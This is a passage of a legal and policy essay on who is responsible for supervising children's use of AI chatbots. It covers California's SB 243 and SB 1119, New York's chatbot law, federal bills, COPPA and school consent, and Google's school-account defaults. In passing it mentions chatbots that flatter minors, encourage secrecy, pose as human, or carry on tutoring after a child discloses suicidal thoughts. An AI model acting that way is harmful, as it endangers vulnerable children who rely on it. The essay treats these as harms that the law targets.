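SB 243, the Companion Chatbot Law that Emma's parents accuse Google of breaking, applies to any "operator". *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) defines an operator as a "person" who offers users in California a platform for talking to companion chatbots. A company that builds a companion app on another firm's model is therefore an operator, but the firm that made the model may not be.

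In ordinary English, a school that gives its pupils chatbot accounts also makes a platform available to them. But a public school district is probably not a "person" for this purpose. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that "person" in the state's False Claims Act did not include public school districts but did include the operators of charter schools. That argument would protect a private school less.

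Some of an operator's duties apply to users of every age. It must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled, and it must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. It may not offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

The operator has three further duties only if it "knows" that a user is a minor. It must tell the child that the chatbot is AI, remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. A provider that sells accounts to elementary schools would find it hard to deny knowing that the users are minors. A child who gave a false birth date may get none of these protections,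 and a child who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night would never get the break reminder.

The word "parent" does not appear in SB 243. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they have made, but the reports include no information that identifies users.

Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of either their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum could matter to a family whose losses are hard to measure. If a court counted each missed reminder as a violation, 60 missed reminders would be worth at least $60,000. The law also preserves duties under other laws, so an operator cannot defeat a negligence claim merely by proving that it complied with SB 243. A breach could help a family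 in such a claim, because section 669 of California's Evidence Code can allow a court to presume that someone who broke a safety statute was careless.

### Tutors and general assistants under SB 243

Whether SB 243 covers a chatbot depends mainly on what the chatbot can do. The law applies to companion chatbots, which give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims concludes that, outside the listed exclusions, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is covered. On that reading, the law probably covers ChatGPT and Gemini, since many teenagers already use such systems for company. The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* and expects continuing uncertainty about general-purpose systems.

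The exclusions don't mention education. One covers video game characters that can discuss only the game, and another covers voice-controlled speakers that do not sustain a relationship. The third covers bots used only for customer service, business operations, internal research, technical assistance, or "productivity and analysis related to source information". A school tutor that answers questions from an assigned textbook might fit that last category. It might also fall outside the basic definition because it cannot sustain a relationship.

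An AI tutor that remembers a pupil, asks about her day and will discuss anything she raises is much harder to exclude. The exclusion also requires that people use the bot only for the listed purposes, so a school might lose it once pupils started confiding in the tutor at night.

Emma's case could test this language. Google could argue that AI Mode is a search tool for analyzing source information, and her parents could point to the months of conversation they allege. Her parents also face a timing problem, because SB 243 took effect in January 2026, after Emma had begun using AI Mode. Another difficulty is that Emma lives in North Carolina, and California courts usually presume that a state law applies only to conduct inside the state. Her lawyers might reply that Google runs the product from California.

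### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's second law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026, about seven weeks before New York's governor signed that state's new law. SB 1119 is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law, even though the company is still defending the suit brought by Adam's parents.

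A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that the Legislature passed as a complement to SB 243, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from anyone under 18 unless the provider could ensure that the chatbots would not engage in harmful conversations.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a provider to determine users' ages, mainly from a signal sent by the device or app store, or else give every user the protections meant for children. A provider can therefore no longer avoid its duties to minors by not knowing which users are minors. From July 2027, a provider that lets children use its chatbot must also assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed version, and take reasonable measures to reduce those risks.

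Parents get a defined role for the first time. A child's account must start with persistent memory and push notifications turned off, and with limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. The provider must promote its parental controls, and only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. This helps children whose parents have never heard of the app, because they keep the strictest settings.

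The provisions on emergencies are weaker than some reports suggest. Lecher writes that a chatbot's operator will have to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. In fact the duty begins when the operator "determines there is a credible and imminent threat", and the operator must then take at least one of two steps:

1. If the child's account is linked to a parent's, notify the parent as soon as practicable, unless doing so would risk serious harm to the child. The operator must also tell the child.
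2. Give the child a direct way to connect with the 988 crisis line or an equivalent.

An operator that gives the child a button for the crisis line has therefore complied, even if it has a linked parent's address and sends that parent nothing. Notifying a parent becomes mandatory, if practicable, only once the operator knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The operator must then also keep the relevant records for at least three years.

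One reason to give operators this choice is that a trained counselor may help sooner than a parent who is asleep. But a crisis line helps only a child who is willing to use it, and OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam to seek help.

A child who suffers actual harm can sue over a breach of the main safeguards, including the crisis protocol, and a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial loss must exceed $1,000. Unlike SB 243, the law does not set minimum damages. They cannot sue over the duty to notify a parent after a death or serious self-harm, or over the risk assessment. Public prosecutors can enforce the whole law, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

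Independent auditors must check providers' compliance, but the first audits are not due until 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That exemption may cover many of the small companion apps that children find on their own.

The Legislature also considered a broader duty and dropped it. An earlier version of the bill, recorded by CalMatters, would have required an operator to ensure that its chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor". The enacted text omits those words. A provider could cite the deletion as evidence that legislators did not want a general statutory duty of care. It would be a poor argument against a negligence claim, because Adam's Law, like SB 243, preserves duties under other laws.

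California's move from SB 243 to SB 1119 may leave a six-month gap in providers' duties to minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three duties to known minors without delaying the deletion, so the deletion should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for a bill signed in 2026. The replacement duties start on July 1. Between those dates, a provider in California would apparently have no statutory duty to remind a child to take a break. The crisis protocol for all users would still be required.

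### New York's ban on unsafe features

Since November 2025, Article 47 of New York's General Business Law has required providers of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they are talking to a machine, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law, Senate Bill 9051B, on October 28, 2026. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that companies have little time to prepare, since the law applies from January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature that a provider may not offer to a minor. They include suggesting that the chatbot is human or has a personal relationship with the user, flattering the user, and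 encouraging secrecy about the conversations. The provider must treat a user as a minor until an age assurance method shows otherwise, and a user's own claim to be an adult is not enough.

This law gives parents no role. They receive no tools or alerts and cannot consent to a forbidden feature for their child, whereas a California parent can turn memory back on. The law also gives families no right to sue, but the attorney general can seek damages and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It voids any contract term that shifts a provider's liability under the law to someone else in exchange for use of the service.

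The definition of a covered chatbot is even broader than California's and includes any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language. It exempts systems for research and technical assistance only if they cannot respond on other topics. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier draft because it would cover tutoring and homework tools in schools. The final wording appears to cover most of them too.

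Applied literally, the law could make an AI tutor less effective. It bars a chatbot from claiming a professional relationship or the role of an authority figure, so calling itself a pupil's tutor is risky. It also bars a chatbot from using information about a user's health or other personal matters from any previous session, so a tutor might have to disregard a pupil's dyslexia if it came up in an earlier session.

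New York's ban on using earlier disclosures might also interfere with protecting a child. Warning signs often build up over days, and a safety system would work better if it could connect a new message with one from the week before. California's definition of persistent memory excludes information necessary for a child's safety, but New York's ban has no such exception. The attorney general might be able to fix this by regulation.

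*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes contrasting reactions to the law. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said several of its categories were broad or undefined, and asked where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. Both can be right, because a broad ban prevents more harmful behavior but also more harmless behavior.

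### The CHATBOT Act and the GUARD Act

Two bills in Congress take opposite views of what parents should decide. One is the CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026. According to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, the bill would create family accounts for overseeing chatbot use by children under 13 and let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and disable rewards and notifications. It would also have providers collect logs of children's conversations.

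Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would require providers to verify users' ages and ban anyone under 18 from AI companions, even with their parents' permission. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026.

The scope of that ban is disputed. ITIF describes it as a ban on AI companions. The digital rights group Public Knowledge argues in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* that the wording would in effect keep minors from almost every AI chatbot. As introduced, the bill defined companions more narrowly than chatbots in general, which supports ITIF's description. But a general chatbot can also act as a companion, and a cautious company might exclude minors from it to avoid penalties.

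Neither bill is law. On November 30, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* reported that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them. In June 2026, the House passed the KIDS Act, a broader package that also covers chatbots. All these bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

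The CHATBOT Act would help families in which a parent sets up the account and monitors it. It would do less for the many children who, as Pew's survey found, use a chatbot without their parents knowing. The GUARD Act would not depend on parents. But if a 15-year-old got past the age check, the provider would treat the child as an adult, and the parents might believe the law had already dealt with the problem.

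### Countries that assign supervision differently

Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, which took effect in March 2026, requires parents to exercise active and continuous care over their children's digital lives, using supervision tools suited to the child's age. Companies must supply those tools if their services are aimed at children or likely to attract them. American states have mostly regulated providers without giving parents a matching duty.

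In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services that come closer to requiring providers to intervene. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, an employee would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Minors would also need a guardian's consent to use AI for emotional companionship. Adam's Law, by contrast, does not require any employee to read or join the conversation.

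Australia relies more on companies and less on parents. It has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025, and parents cannot waive the ban. The ban does not generally cover standalone chatbots, but industry codes in force since March 2026 require providers of AI companions to keep sexual content and material promoting self-harm from minors.

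The European Union's AI Act and the UK's Online Safety Act also impose duties on companies but none on parents. The UK law was written for search engines and services where users share content, so a chatbot that only talks privately with one user can fall outside it. The UK government said in February 2026 that it would close that gap for illegal content.

### Parents first, or a duty of care for providers

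ITIF argues that most solutions should start with parents, because families differ and the same feature may harm one child and help another. It proposes a "child flag" that a parent could set once on a device to identify the user as a child to apps and websites. It opposes mandatory time limits partly because children can evade them with a second account. It also opposes a statutory duty of care, arguing that "harm" is too vague and that companies might respond by blocking useful conversations about mental health, sexuality or eating disorders.

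But ITIF does not want to leave everything to parents. It supports crisis protocols and would require AI companions that act like teachers, therapists or nurses to report abuse much as those professionals must. It also warns that giving parents conversation logs could endanger children whose parents do not have their interests at heart. Its proposal therefore depends on controls that parents will use and on limits to what parents can see.

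Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors when they design, develop and operate chatbots. Companies would also have to test for such harms and publish the results. The group's main reason is that companies can drop voluntary safeguards when they become inconvenient. It cites a finding that large AI companies had followed only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It adds that teenagers may move to chatbots with weaker safeguards without their parents' knowledge, which is a problem for any plan that relies first on parents.

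The group also points to Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Disney has opened the bidding for a license to Character.AI's technology at $20 million. A family that wins damages from a bankrupt company may collect little of the money, so prevention matters more when the provider is small or failing.

ITIF is right that a duty of care would be vague, but providers already face a vague duty in negligence, as *Garcia* showed. A federal statute could make that duty clearer by specifying the tests a company must run. If the word "operate" covered only routine maintenance, the duty would resemble the existing duty of careful design, but if it covered responding to a conversation that the company's system had flagged, the duty would come close to one of supervision.

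Before the 2026 state laws, Public Knowledge argued that a ban on minors, such as the one in the GUARD Act, deprives them of educational and creative uses while letting companies neglect safety for everyone else. It preferred to let minors use a version of the chatbot with harmful features removed or adjusted. It also objected to some of the new liability proposals because it feared that making developers liable for what others build would drive out small open-source projects, which cannot afford lawsuits. It thought existing product liability law might already be enough.

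Adam's Law comes fairly close to that preference, but it does not remove the incentive that worried Public Knowledge. A provider that bars children avoids the risk assessment, the parental controls and the crisis provisions for minors, and mainly has to check ages and publish a description of its method. For a company with few young customers, that may be the cheapest way to comply. Any child who still got in would have only the protections the company gives adults.

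## Passing supervision from one party to another by consent and contract

Families, schools and providers decide much of how a child uses AI through consent forms, contracts, terms of use and default settings. These arrangements can give permission to use a system, transfer the work of supervising the child, or transfer liability if the supervision fails, but doing one of these does not necessarily do the others. For example, a parent who agrees to an AI tutor has not agreed to read the child's conversations with it, and a school that hires a company to read them may still be liable if the company misses something.

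### Permission, work and liability

Suppose a school wants pupils to practice algebra in the evenings on an AI tutor run by an outside company. A father signs the school's form allowing his son to use the tutor, but the form probably does not specify who will check their conversations. The father may assume the school will, since it chose the tutor, while the school may assume a parent is nearby. If the school pays a monitoring company to scan the conversations, it passes on part of the work, but the contract alone cannot determine whether the school is liable for the company's mistakes.

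The monitoring company might agree to indemnify the school, which means repaying any damages the school has to pay. The boy is not a party to that agreement, so he can still sue the school if it owed him a duty. If the company goes bankrupt, the school bears the cost.

A parent who signs a release agrees in advance that the child will not sue. English law does not let a school or company use a contract or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. American states differ on whether a parent can waive a child's claim. In *Hohe v. San Diego Unified School District* (1990), a 15-year-old was injured in a hypnotism show at her high school. The California Court of Appeal accepted that her father could release the school on her behalf, but let her case continue because it was unclear how much his release covered.

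### The swimming lesson in Woodland

On July 5, 2000, a ten-year-old pupil from a junior school in Essex, England, got into difficulties during a swimming lesson and suffered a severe brain injury. The lesson was part of the curriculum and took place in school hours, but an independent contractor, not the council responsible for the school, had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. Someone who chooses a contractor carefully is not usually liable for the contractor's negligence.

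In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the council could nevertheless be liable because, on the facts alleged, its duty was non-delegable. The holder of a non-delegable duty may give the work to someone else but remains liable if that person does it carelessly. Lord Sumption, in the main judgment, quoted Victorian cases in which the holder could bargain for an indemnity from a contractor but remained liable to the injured person.

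Sumption identified five features of cases like this one:

1. The claimant is a child, a patient or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. An existing relationship places the claimant in the defendant's actual custody, charge or care, and a court can infer from it a positive duty to protect the claimant.
3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant performs that duty personally or through others.
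4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of the duty, and the third party exercises the defendant's custody or care of the claimant while performing it.
5. The third party is negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

The court limited schools' liability for other people's negligence. Sumption excluded extracurricular activities outside school hours, such as holiday trips, and people with no delegated control over the child, such as bus drivers or zoo staff. A school is also not liable for a contractor's negligence if its own duty was only to arrange the service and it chose the contractor carefully. He gave the example of an education authority that had to arrange and pay for children's transport, and was not liable for the negligence of the taxi firm it hired.

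Lady Hale tested the result on three hypothetical girls, each injured in a carelessly run swimming lesson. One attends a fee-paying school, another a school that employs its own swimming teachers, and the third a state school that uses a contractor. Without a non-delegable duty, only the third girl would be unable to sue her school. Hale also observed that large organizations may now outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. A school that relies on a small AI company is in much the same position as those organizations.

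The ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead. In 2015 the High Court found that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had both been negligent, which made the council liable.

Parents can transfer more of their responsibility for supervision than schools can. Sumption noted that parents would not normally be liable for the negligence of a swimming instructor they had left their child with. By the same reasoning, an English mother who chooses a reputable AI tutor for her son would not normally be liable for the company's mistakes, though she could still be negligent herself if she ignored a warning.

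### An AI tutor set for homework

Suppose an English school requires 12-year-olds to do their math homework on an outside company's AI tutor. One evening a pupil tells the tutor that she is thinking of suicide, and because the company designed it carelessly, the tutor carries on with the math. Under *Woodland*, her family would have a stronger argument against the school than an American family would, but a court would have to extend the decision.

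Some of Sumption's reasoning fits AI tutors well. The pupil is a child who cannot choose a different tutor or change how this one works. Sumption thought it important that parents generally know nothing about a school's contractors and have no influence over them, and this is at least as true of software.

The difficulty is that a school has little control to hand over at nine in the evening, when the pupil is in her parents' custody. At the pool, the council's contractors exercised the school's own control over the child. However, Sumption said the duty could apply at other times and places where a school carries out its educational functions. He also held that the school must have control over the child for the purpose of the function, but need not control the place where the injury happens. A school that can punish a pupil for not finishing her homework has some control over her evening,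 but much less than a swimming teacher has over a child in the water.

The family would also have to show what the school had delegated. Keeping children safe is an essential part of a swimming lesson, as Hale pointed out, and it is a lifeguard's only purpose, but it is less obviously part of teaching fractions. A court might decide that the school had delegated only the teaching, or even that the tutor was a teaching material, like a textbook, rather than someone the school had entrusted with the pupil. The family's case would be stronger if the school had told parents that the tutor would report worrying messages, and stronger still if the pupil had been using the tutor in a classroom, where she was in the school's custody.

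American courts also recognize non-delegable duties, such as when a contractor does especially dangerous work. But the custody rule and immunities such as California's section 44808 would usually defeat the pupil's claim against her school anyway.

### COPPA and the age of 13

The main federal law on parents' consent to online services is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A company that runs a service for children under 13, or that knows a user is under 13, must notify a parent and obtain "verifiable parental consent" before collecting the child's personal information. Ways to verify consent include a signed form, a payment card or a video call with trained staff.

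A chatbot cannot work without collecting what a child types, so a parent who consents to the collection under COPPA in effect permits the child to use the chatbot. That consent does not commit the parent to supervising the child or release the company from liability. COPPA does not require anyone's consent once the child turns 13, and Adam Raine, Sewell Setzer and Emma were all at least 13 during most or all of the conversations their parents complain about.

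### When a school consents for the parents

MediaPost's *Google Defeats New Mexico AG's Lawsuit Over Student's Privacy* reports that FTC guidance lets a school consent in place of parents if the company uses the information for an educational purpose the school has authorized. Teachers then do not have to collect a signature from every parent before using a new app, but some parents may never hear of the app.

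New Mexico's attorney general challenged Google over this practice in 2020, alleging that the company used its education software to spy on pupils for commercial purposes. Google replied that it had properly used schools as parents' agents or intermediaries, according to Hunton's *New Mexico AG Suit Against Google Regarding Alleged Violations of COPPA Dismissed*. An agent can decide for the parents, whereas an intermediary asks them and passes on their answer.

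Judge Nancy Freudenthal dismissed the COPPA claim that September. Justia's *U.S. District Court Judge Sides with Google in Student Privacy Lawsuit* explains that she found the FTC's guidance persuasive, though it did not bind her. She wrote that notifying parents directly and getting their consent "might be preferred in a perfect world" but that the Act required only reasonable efforts, according to Claims Journal's *US Judge Dismisses New Mexico Privacy Claims Against Google* (2020). The law firm ZwillGen also quotes her as finding it persuasive that schools could obtain consent as intermediaries even where a company collected information for other commercial purposes. That reasoning protects parents' choice only if schools consult them before accepting Google's terms.

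In the privacy suit *Schwarz v. Google*, parents are contesting Google's argument that schools' consent was enough. In their reply of August 2025, quoted by MLex (2025), they told Judge Richard Seeborg that Google was using laws meant to protect children's privacy to undermine it, and called this a "radical position" with no support in the law. Google also argued that COPPA, as federal law, preempts (overrides) their state-law claims. Another federal judge, Casey Pitts, rejected a preemption argument in a case about apps that tracked children, Courthouse News reported. Google could distinguish that case because no school had consented to the tracking.

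The outcome will interest other companies. Law360's *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short* describes a proposed class action in Washington State over data from Microsoft 365 and Minecraft Education. Microsoft, too, argues that federal law preempts some of the claims, and it says the students had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

Schools are reasonable substitutes for parents when the decision is about education. They can compare spelling apps better than most parents. But a school that consents to a general chatbot also consents to the collection of whatever pupils confide in it at home, and the school has no special knowledge of what a family would want to keep private. The case for asking parents directly is stronger for an open-ended chatbot than for a tool that only marks spelling.

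### Edmodo and the unfinished federal rule

The FTC has objected to companies that use contracts to shift their COPPA duties onto schools. In 2023 it accused Edmodo, an online classroom platform, of collecting children's information without valid consent and using it for advertising. Edmodo's terms made schools and teachers solely responsible for complying with COPPA, but the FTC said the company did not give them the information they needed to do so. The FTC called this an unfair practice. Edmodo agreed to a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay. Because the case settled, no court tested the FTC's argument, but other providers have reason to doubt that such a clause will protect them.

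In 2024 the FTC proposed adding an exception to its COPPA rule that would let schools consent in place of parents if they had a written agreement with the provider. It left the exception out of the final rule, published in April 2025, because the Department of Education was planning to revise its own regulations on pupils' records. School consent therefore still depends on guidance that a court may choose not to follow. The rule does not settle how far a provider can use pupils' information to improve its products, or whether parents can refuse once a school has agreed.

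The final rule adds a requirement that companies generally get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosing information to train AI is not integral. It is unclear whether a school could give that consent.

### The objection to opt-out access

In May 2025 Google told parents who managed their children's accounts through Family Link, its parental control service, that children under 13 would soon be able to use Gemini. Parents could turn off access, and Google would tell them when a child first used it. Google also advised parents to remind their children that Gemini is not human and not to enter sensitive information.

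The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the FTC to investigate. In EPIC's *Potential COPPA Violations in Google's Rollout of AI Chatbot Gemini to Children* (2025), they argued that adding a chatbot was a material change to the data collection parents had already accepted, so Google needed fresh consent before any child used Gemini. They argued that an opt-out was not consent and that Google "cannot shift responsibility onto parents by offering recommendations and an opt-out mechanism".

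Their argument about consent depends on whether adding Gemini was a material change. It probably was, since a chatbot prompts a child to disclose far more than a search box does. Google's best answer is that these parents had already agreed to a managed account, received an email and had a way to turn Gemini off. Emma's parents say they had much less. But an unread email is not evidence that a parent agreed to explain to a seven-year-old what a chatbot is.

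### Terms that nobody checks

On October 13, 2026, a mother brought a proposed class action against OpenAI on behalf of her children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. She challenges the company's terms of use, including the parental-consent term OpenAI relies on in *Raine*. She alleges that a child can open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue", and that OpenAI does not contact parents. The complaint accuses OpenAI of using information from millions of children to train its models, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*.

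Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) explains the legal theory behind a mother's suit. Under section 1568.5 of California's Civil Code, a minor's claim that a parent has consented "shall not be considered to be consent". The mother also relies on section 6701 of the Family Code, which makes a few kinds of contract with minors void from the start, including those about personal property the minor does not immediately possess or control. If OpenAI's terms are void, the clause that sends disputes to private arbitration is void too.

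The section 6701 argument may be hard to win. Minors in California can usually make contracts, though they can cancel them, and a federal appeals court refused to treat Facebook's terms as void under that section in *C.M.D. v. Facebook* (2015). The mother's lawyers say theirs is the first case to ask California courts to apply these laws to an AI company. They argue that someone who makes wine from stolen grapes owes the value of the wine. They want restitution that includes a share of OpenAI or its cash value, but winning would not require OpenAI to supervise anyone.

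A term requiring parental consent does very little for supervision if the company never checks that a parent has consented. A parent who does not know about a child's account has not given permission and cannot supervise its use. The term is mainly useful to the company, which can close an account that breaks the rules and can argue in court that the child misused the product. But a family can also use the term against the company, by arguing that it acknowledged children need an adult's involvement and then did not find out whether they had it.

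Verified consent is more useful because the parent learns that the account exists and the provider has someone to contact. But the provider has to collect personal information from parents, and a teenager whose parents are absent or hostile may lose access to something helpful. A parent who verifies consent by entering a card number may still never look at the child's conversations.

### Google's changes to school accounts in 2026

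A default setting applies unless someone changes it, so a company that changes a default can give other people work without asking them to sign anything. *Z.G. v. Google* is a suit about a ten-year-old whom a predator allegedly abused through the chat service Discord. *Meta Verdict Sharpens EdTech Litigation Against Google's Chromebooks* (Nhando, 2026) reports that the complaint blames the "virtually unrestricted" internet access that school Chromebooks allegedly had by default. Google's changes to AI in school accounts raise the same issue on a much larger scale.

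Google Classroom is a platform for setting and handing in schoolwork. Until August 2026, Google turned Gemini on in Classroom only for students aged 18 and over. It then opened a Gemini tab to students of all ages in districts that had already given students access to the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. Districts that had turned Gemini off for students were not affected.

Schools complained that they had no time to vet the change. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio learned of it from a news story. Gemini was off at Plymouth because most teachers had no training in it. Tammy Wincup, who runs the school safety company Securly, said administrators had to play "whack-a-mole" to find out where pupils could use Gemini. In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for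 schools*, Torney objects that Google adds features to student accounts and leaves IT administrators to notice. He describes another new setting, also on by default, that uses pupils' saved activity and location to personalize recommendations.

Google replied that it had announced the plan in June, that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time, and that the new tab was grounded in pupils' course materials. In *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead*, published that June, its product lead for Classroom, Mennuti (2026), promised that teachers would be able to see how pupils were using its teacher-led activities and wrote that Google does not train AI models on schools' data. The affected districts had accepted some form of Gemini before. But accepting an app for some pupils does not amount to choosing a chatbot for the youngest ones, and a busy administrator's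 silence is no better evidence of consent than a parent's failure to respond to an unread email. Google could have supplied Gemini switched off, as Jiang notes Microsoft does with its Copilot chatbot, which administrators can turn on only for pupils aged 13 or over.

In September the country's two largest school districts, New York and Los Angeles, announced one-year moratoriums on pupils' use of generative AI. On November 3 Google's head of education, Phillips (2026), announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* that Google would reverse its default and turn AI features off in school accounts for pupils below college age. They will stay off until "school administrators explicitly turn them on", according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students at schools* (2026). The change takes effect next year.

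However, Google will also turn off its search engine, and a school that wants Search back must accept the AI that comes with it. *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) reports that pupils at a school that refuses will see a message from their school saying that Search is unavailable. Parents and pupils may therefore blame the school for a condition that Google set.

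Google says that schools should have control over AI in their classrooms, and that it cannot take AI out of Search. ABC News reported that Los Angeles still disabled the AI summaries in Google searches on its pupils' devices in November. This suggests that a large district could turn off at least some AI features, although Google could reasonably reply that hiding a summary is different from removing AI from the system that ranks the results. Schools can also change search engines, and some are considering it.

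The new default is a better way of giving permission than the August one because someone at the school has to make a decision. It also makes the school's responsibility clearer, since an administrator who turned on a chatbot cannot easily say later that the school did not know pupils had it. But the decision is less free than it looks if pupils need Search for their schoolwork. Several Democratic members of Congress accused Google of using its dominance in search to "coerce" schools and asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate. The FTC's head of consumer protection told senators that the agency took the issue very seriously but would not say whether it had begun investigating.

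Parents filed a class action against Google on December 1 in a federal court in Marshall, Texas, seeking a court order rather than damages. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a statement from one of the organizations representing them, says they want Google to disable the AI features in its education products. Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026) reports that they would alternatively accept an order requiring Google to let schools and parents control whether pupils interact with AI. This alternative could give parents a power they lacked under both of Google's defaults, which left the decision to the school.

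Google responded that it designs its tools to support learning, not to maximize screen time, and that schools can already set "digital curfews". If those curfews work as Google describes, they weaken a school's argument that it can do nothing about a pupil's use of a school account at night, but they do not help with a computer the family owns. One of the parents suing told Bloomberg that she had tried to keep her son away from screens but bought him a Chromebook so he could do his homework online. She now tries to stop him from relying on AI for homework, and worries about what will happen to his trust in her "if I have to monitor every single keystroke".

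## Whether anyone can be held to supervise what they cannot see or limit

Parents or a school that could neither see nor change a child's conversation with an AI companion are not answerable for each message in it. They are still responsible for deciding whether the child should have the system at all, and for responding to signs that something is wrong.

The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

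1. A person deserves blame for failing to supervise a child only if they could have known of the danger.
2. They must also have been able to prevent it.
3. Parents and schools can neither read nor shape a child's private conversation with an AI system.
4. Parents and schools therefore deserve no blame for what the conversation contains.

Philosophers usually accept something like the first two premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes two conditions for praise or blame: control over an action and awareness of it. Section 316 also separates control from awareness in its conditions for parents' liability, as does a model jury instruction for North Carolina in the UNC School of Government's *Negligence Issue* (1992). Both legal texts cover what parents "should have known", which makes the first premise less useful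 to an inattentive parent.

### What an adult should have known

Constructive knowledge is knowledge that a court attributes to people who lacked it but would have had it if they had made reasonable inquiries. The encyclopedia illustrates the moral version with John, who presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him unless he threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such a failure a "benighting act", and most philosophers think that ignorance is not a full excuse when the person is to blame for it. A father who deletes the school's email about a new chatbot without reading it may likewise be to blame for his ignorance.

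Some philosophers would still excuse the father unless he realized, when he deleted the email, that he was doing wrong and what might follow. Few people think about that while clearing an inbox, so this view would excuse most careless parents. George Sher disagrees, and gives the example of a mother who deals with an unexpected problem at her children's school and forgets that she has left the dog in the car. Sher thinks she is to blame because she could and should have remembered, even though she never chose to neglect the dog. Negligence law is closer to Sher's view, since courts compare what people did with what a reasonable person would have done.

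Without some limit, a duty to inquire would require every parent to read everything. The Alaska Supreme Court set a strict limit in *Dinsmore-Poff v. Alvord* (1999). Brian Hall had been violent since early childhood, and his mother and stepfather knew that at 15 he had shot a boy in the hand with a stolen pistol. He then did well on probation. In April 1993, at 17, he murdered Mickey Dinsmore with another stolen gun. Dinsmore's family argued that the parents should have enforced a curfew and regularly searched Hall's belongings.

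The court ruled for the parents. It held that general knowledge of a child's dangerous tendencies is not enough, and that a claimant must show the parents had reason to know of a specific, present need and opportunity to restrain the child. It reasoned that after almost any injury, a claimant can describe stricter surveillance that might have revealed the danger, and that liability on that basis would come close to making parents "insurers and prison wardens". Hindsight is an even more serious concern with chatbots, because the provider may have kept the whole conversation, and a two-line warning among thousands of messages looks obvious once a lawyer has highlighted it.

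*Dinsmore-Poff* concerned danger to strangers, and a parent's moral duty to their own child should begin on weaker evidence. Asking a tired daughter what is keeping her awake takes much less effort, and is much less intrusive, than searching a teenager's room every week. But the parent still needs some reason to ask. In *Morpheus*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) did not accept the fact that children in general occasionally break their parents' rules as reason enough.

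### The power to withhold a device or refuse a tool

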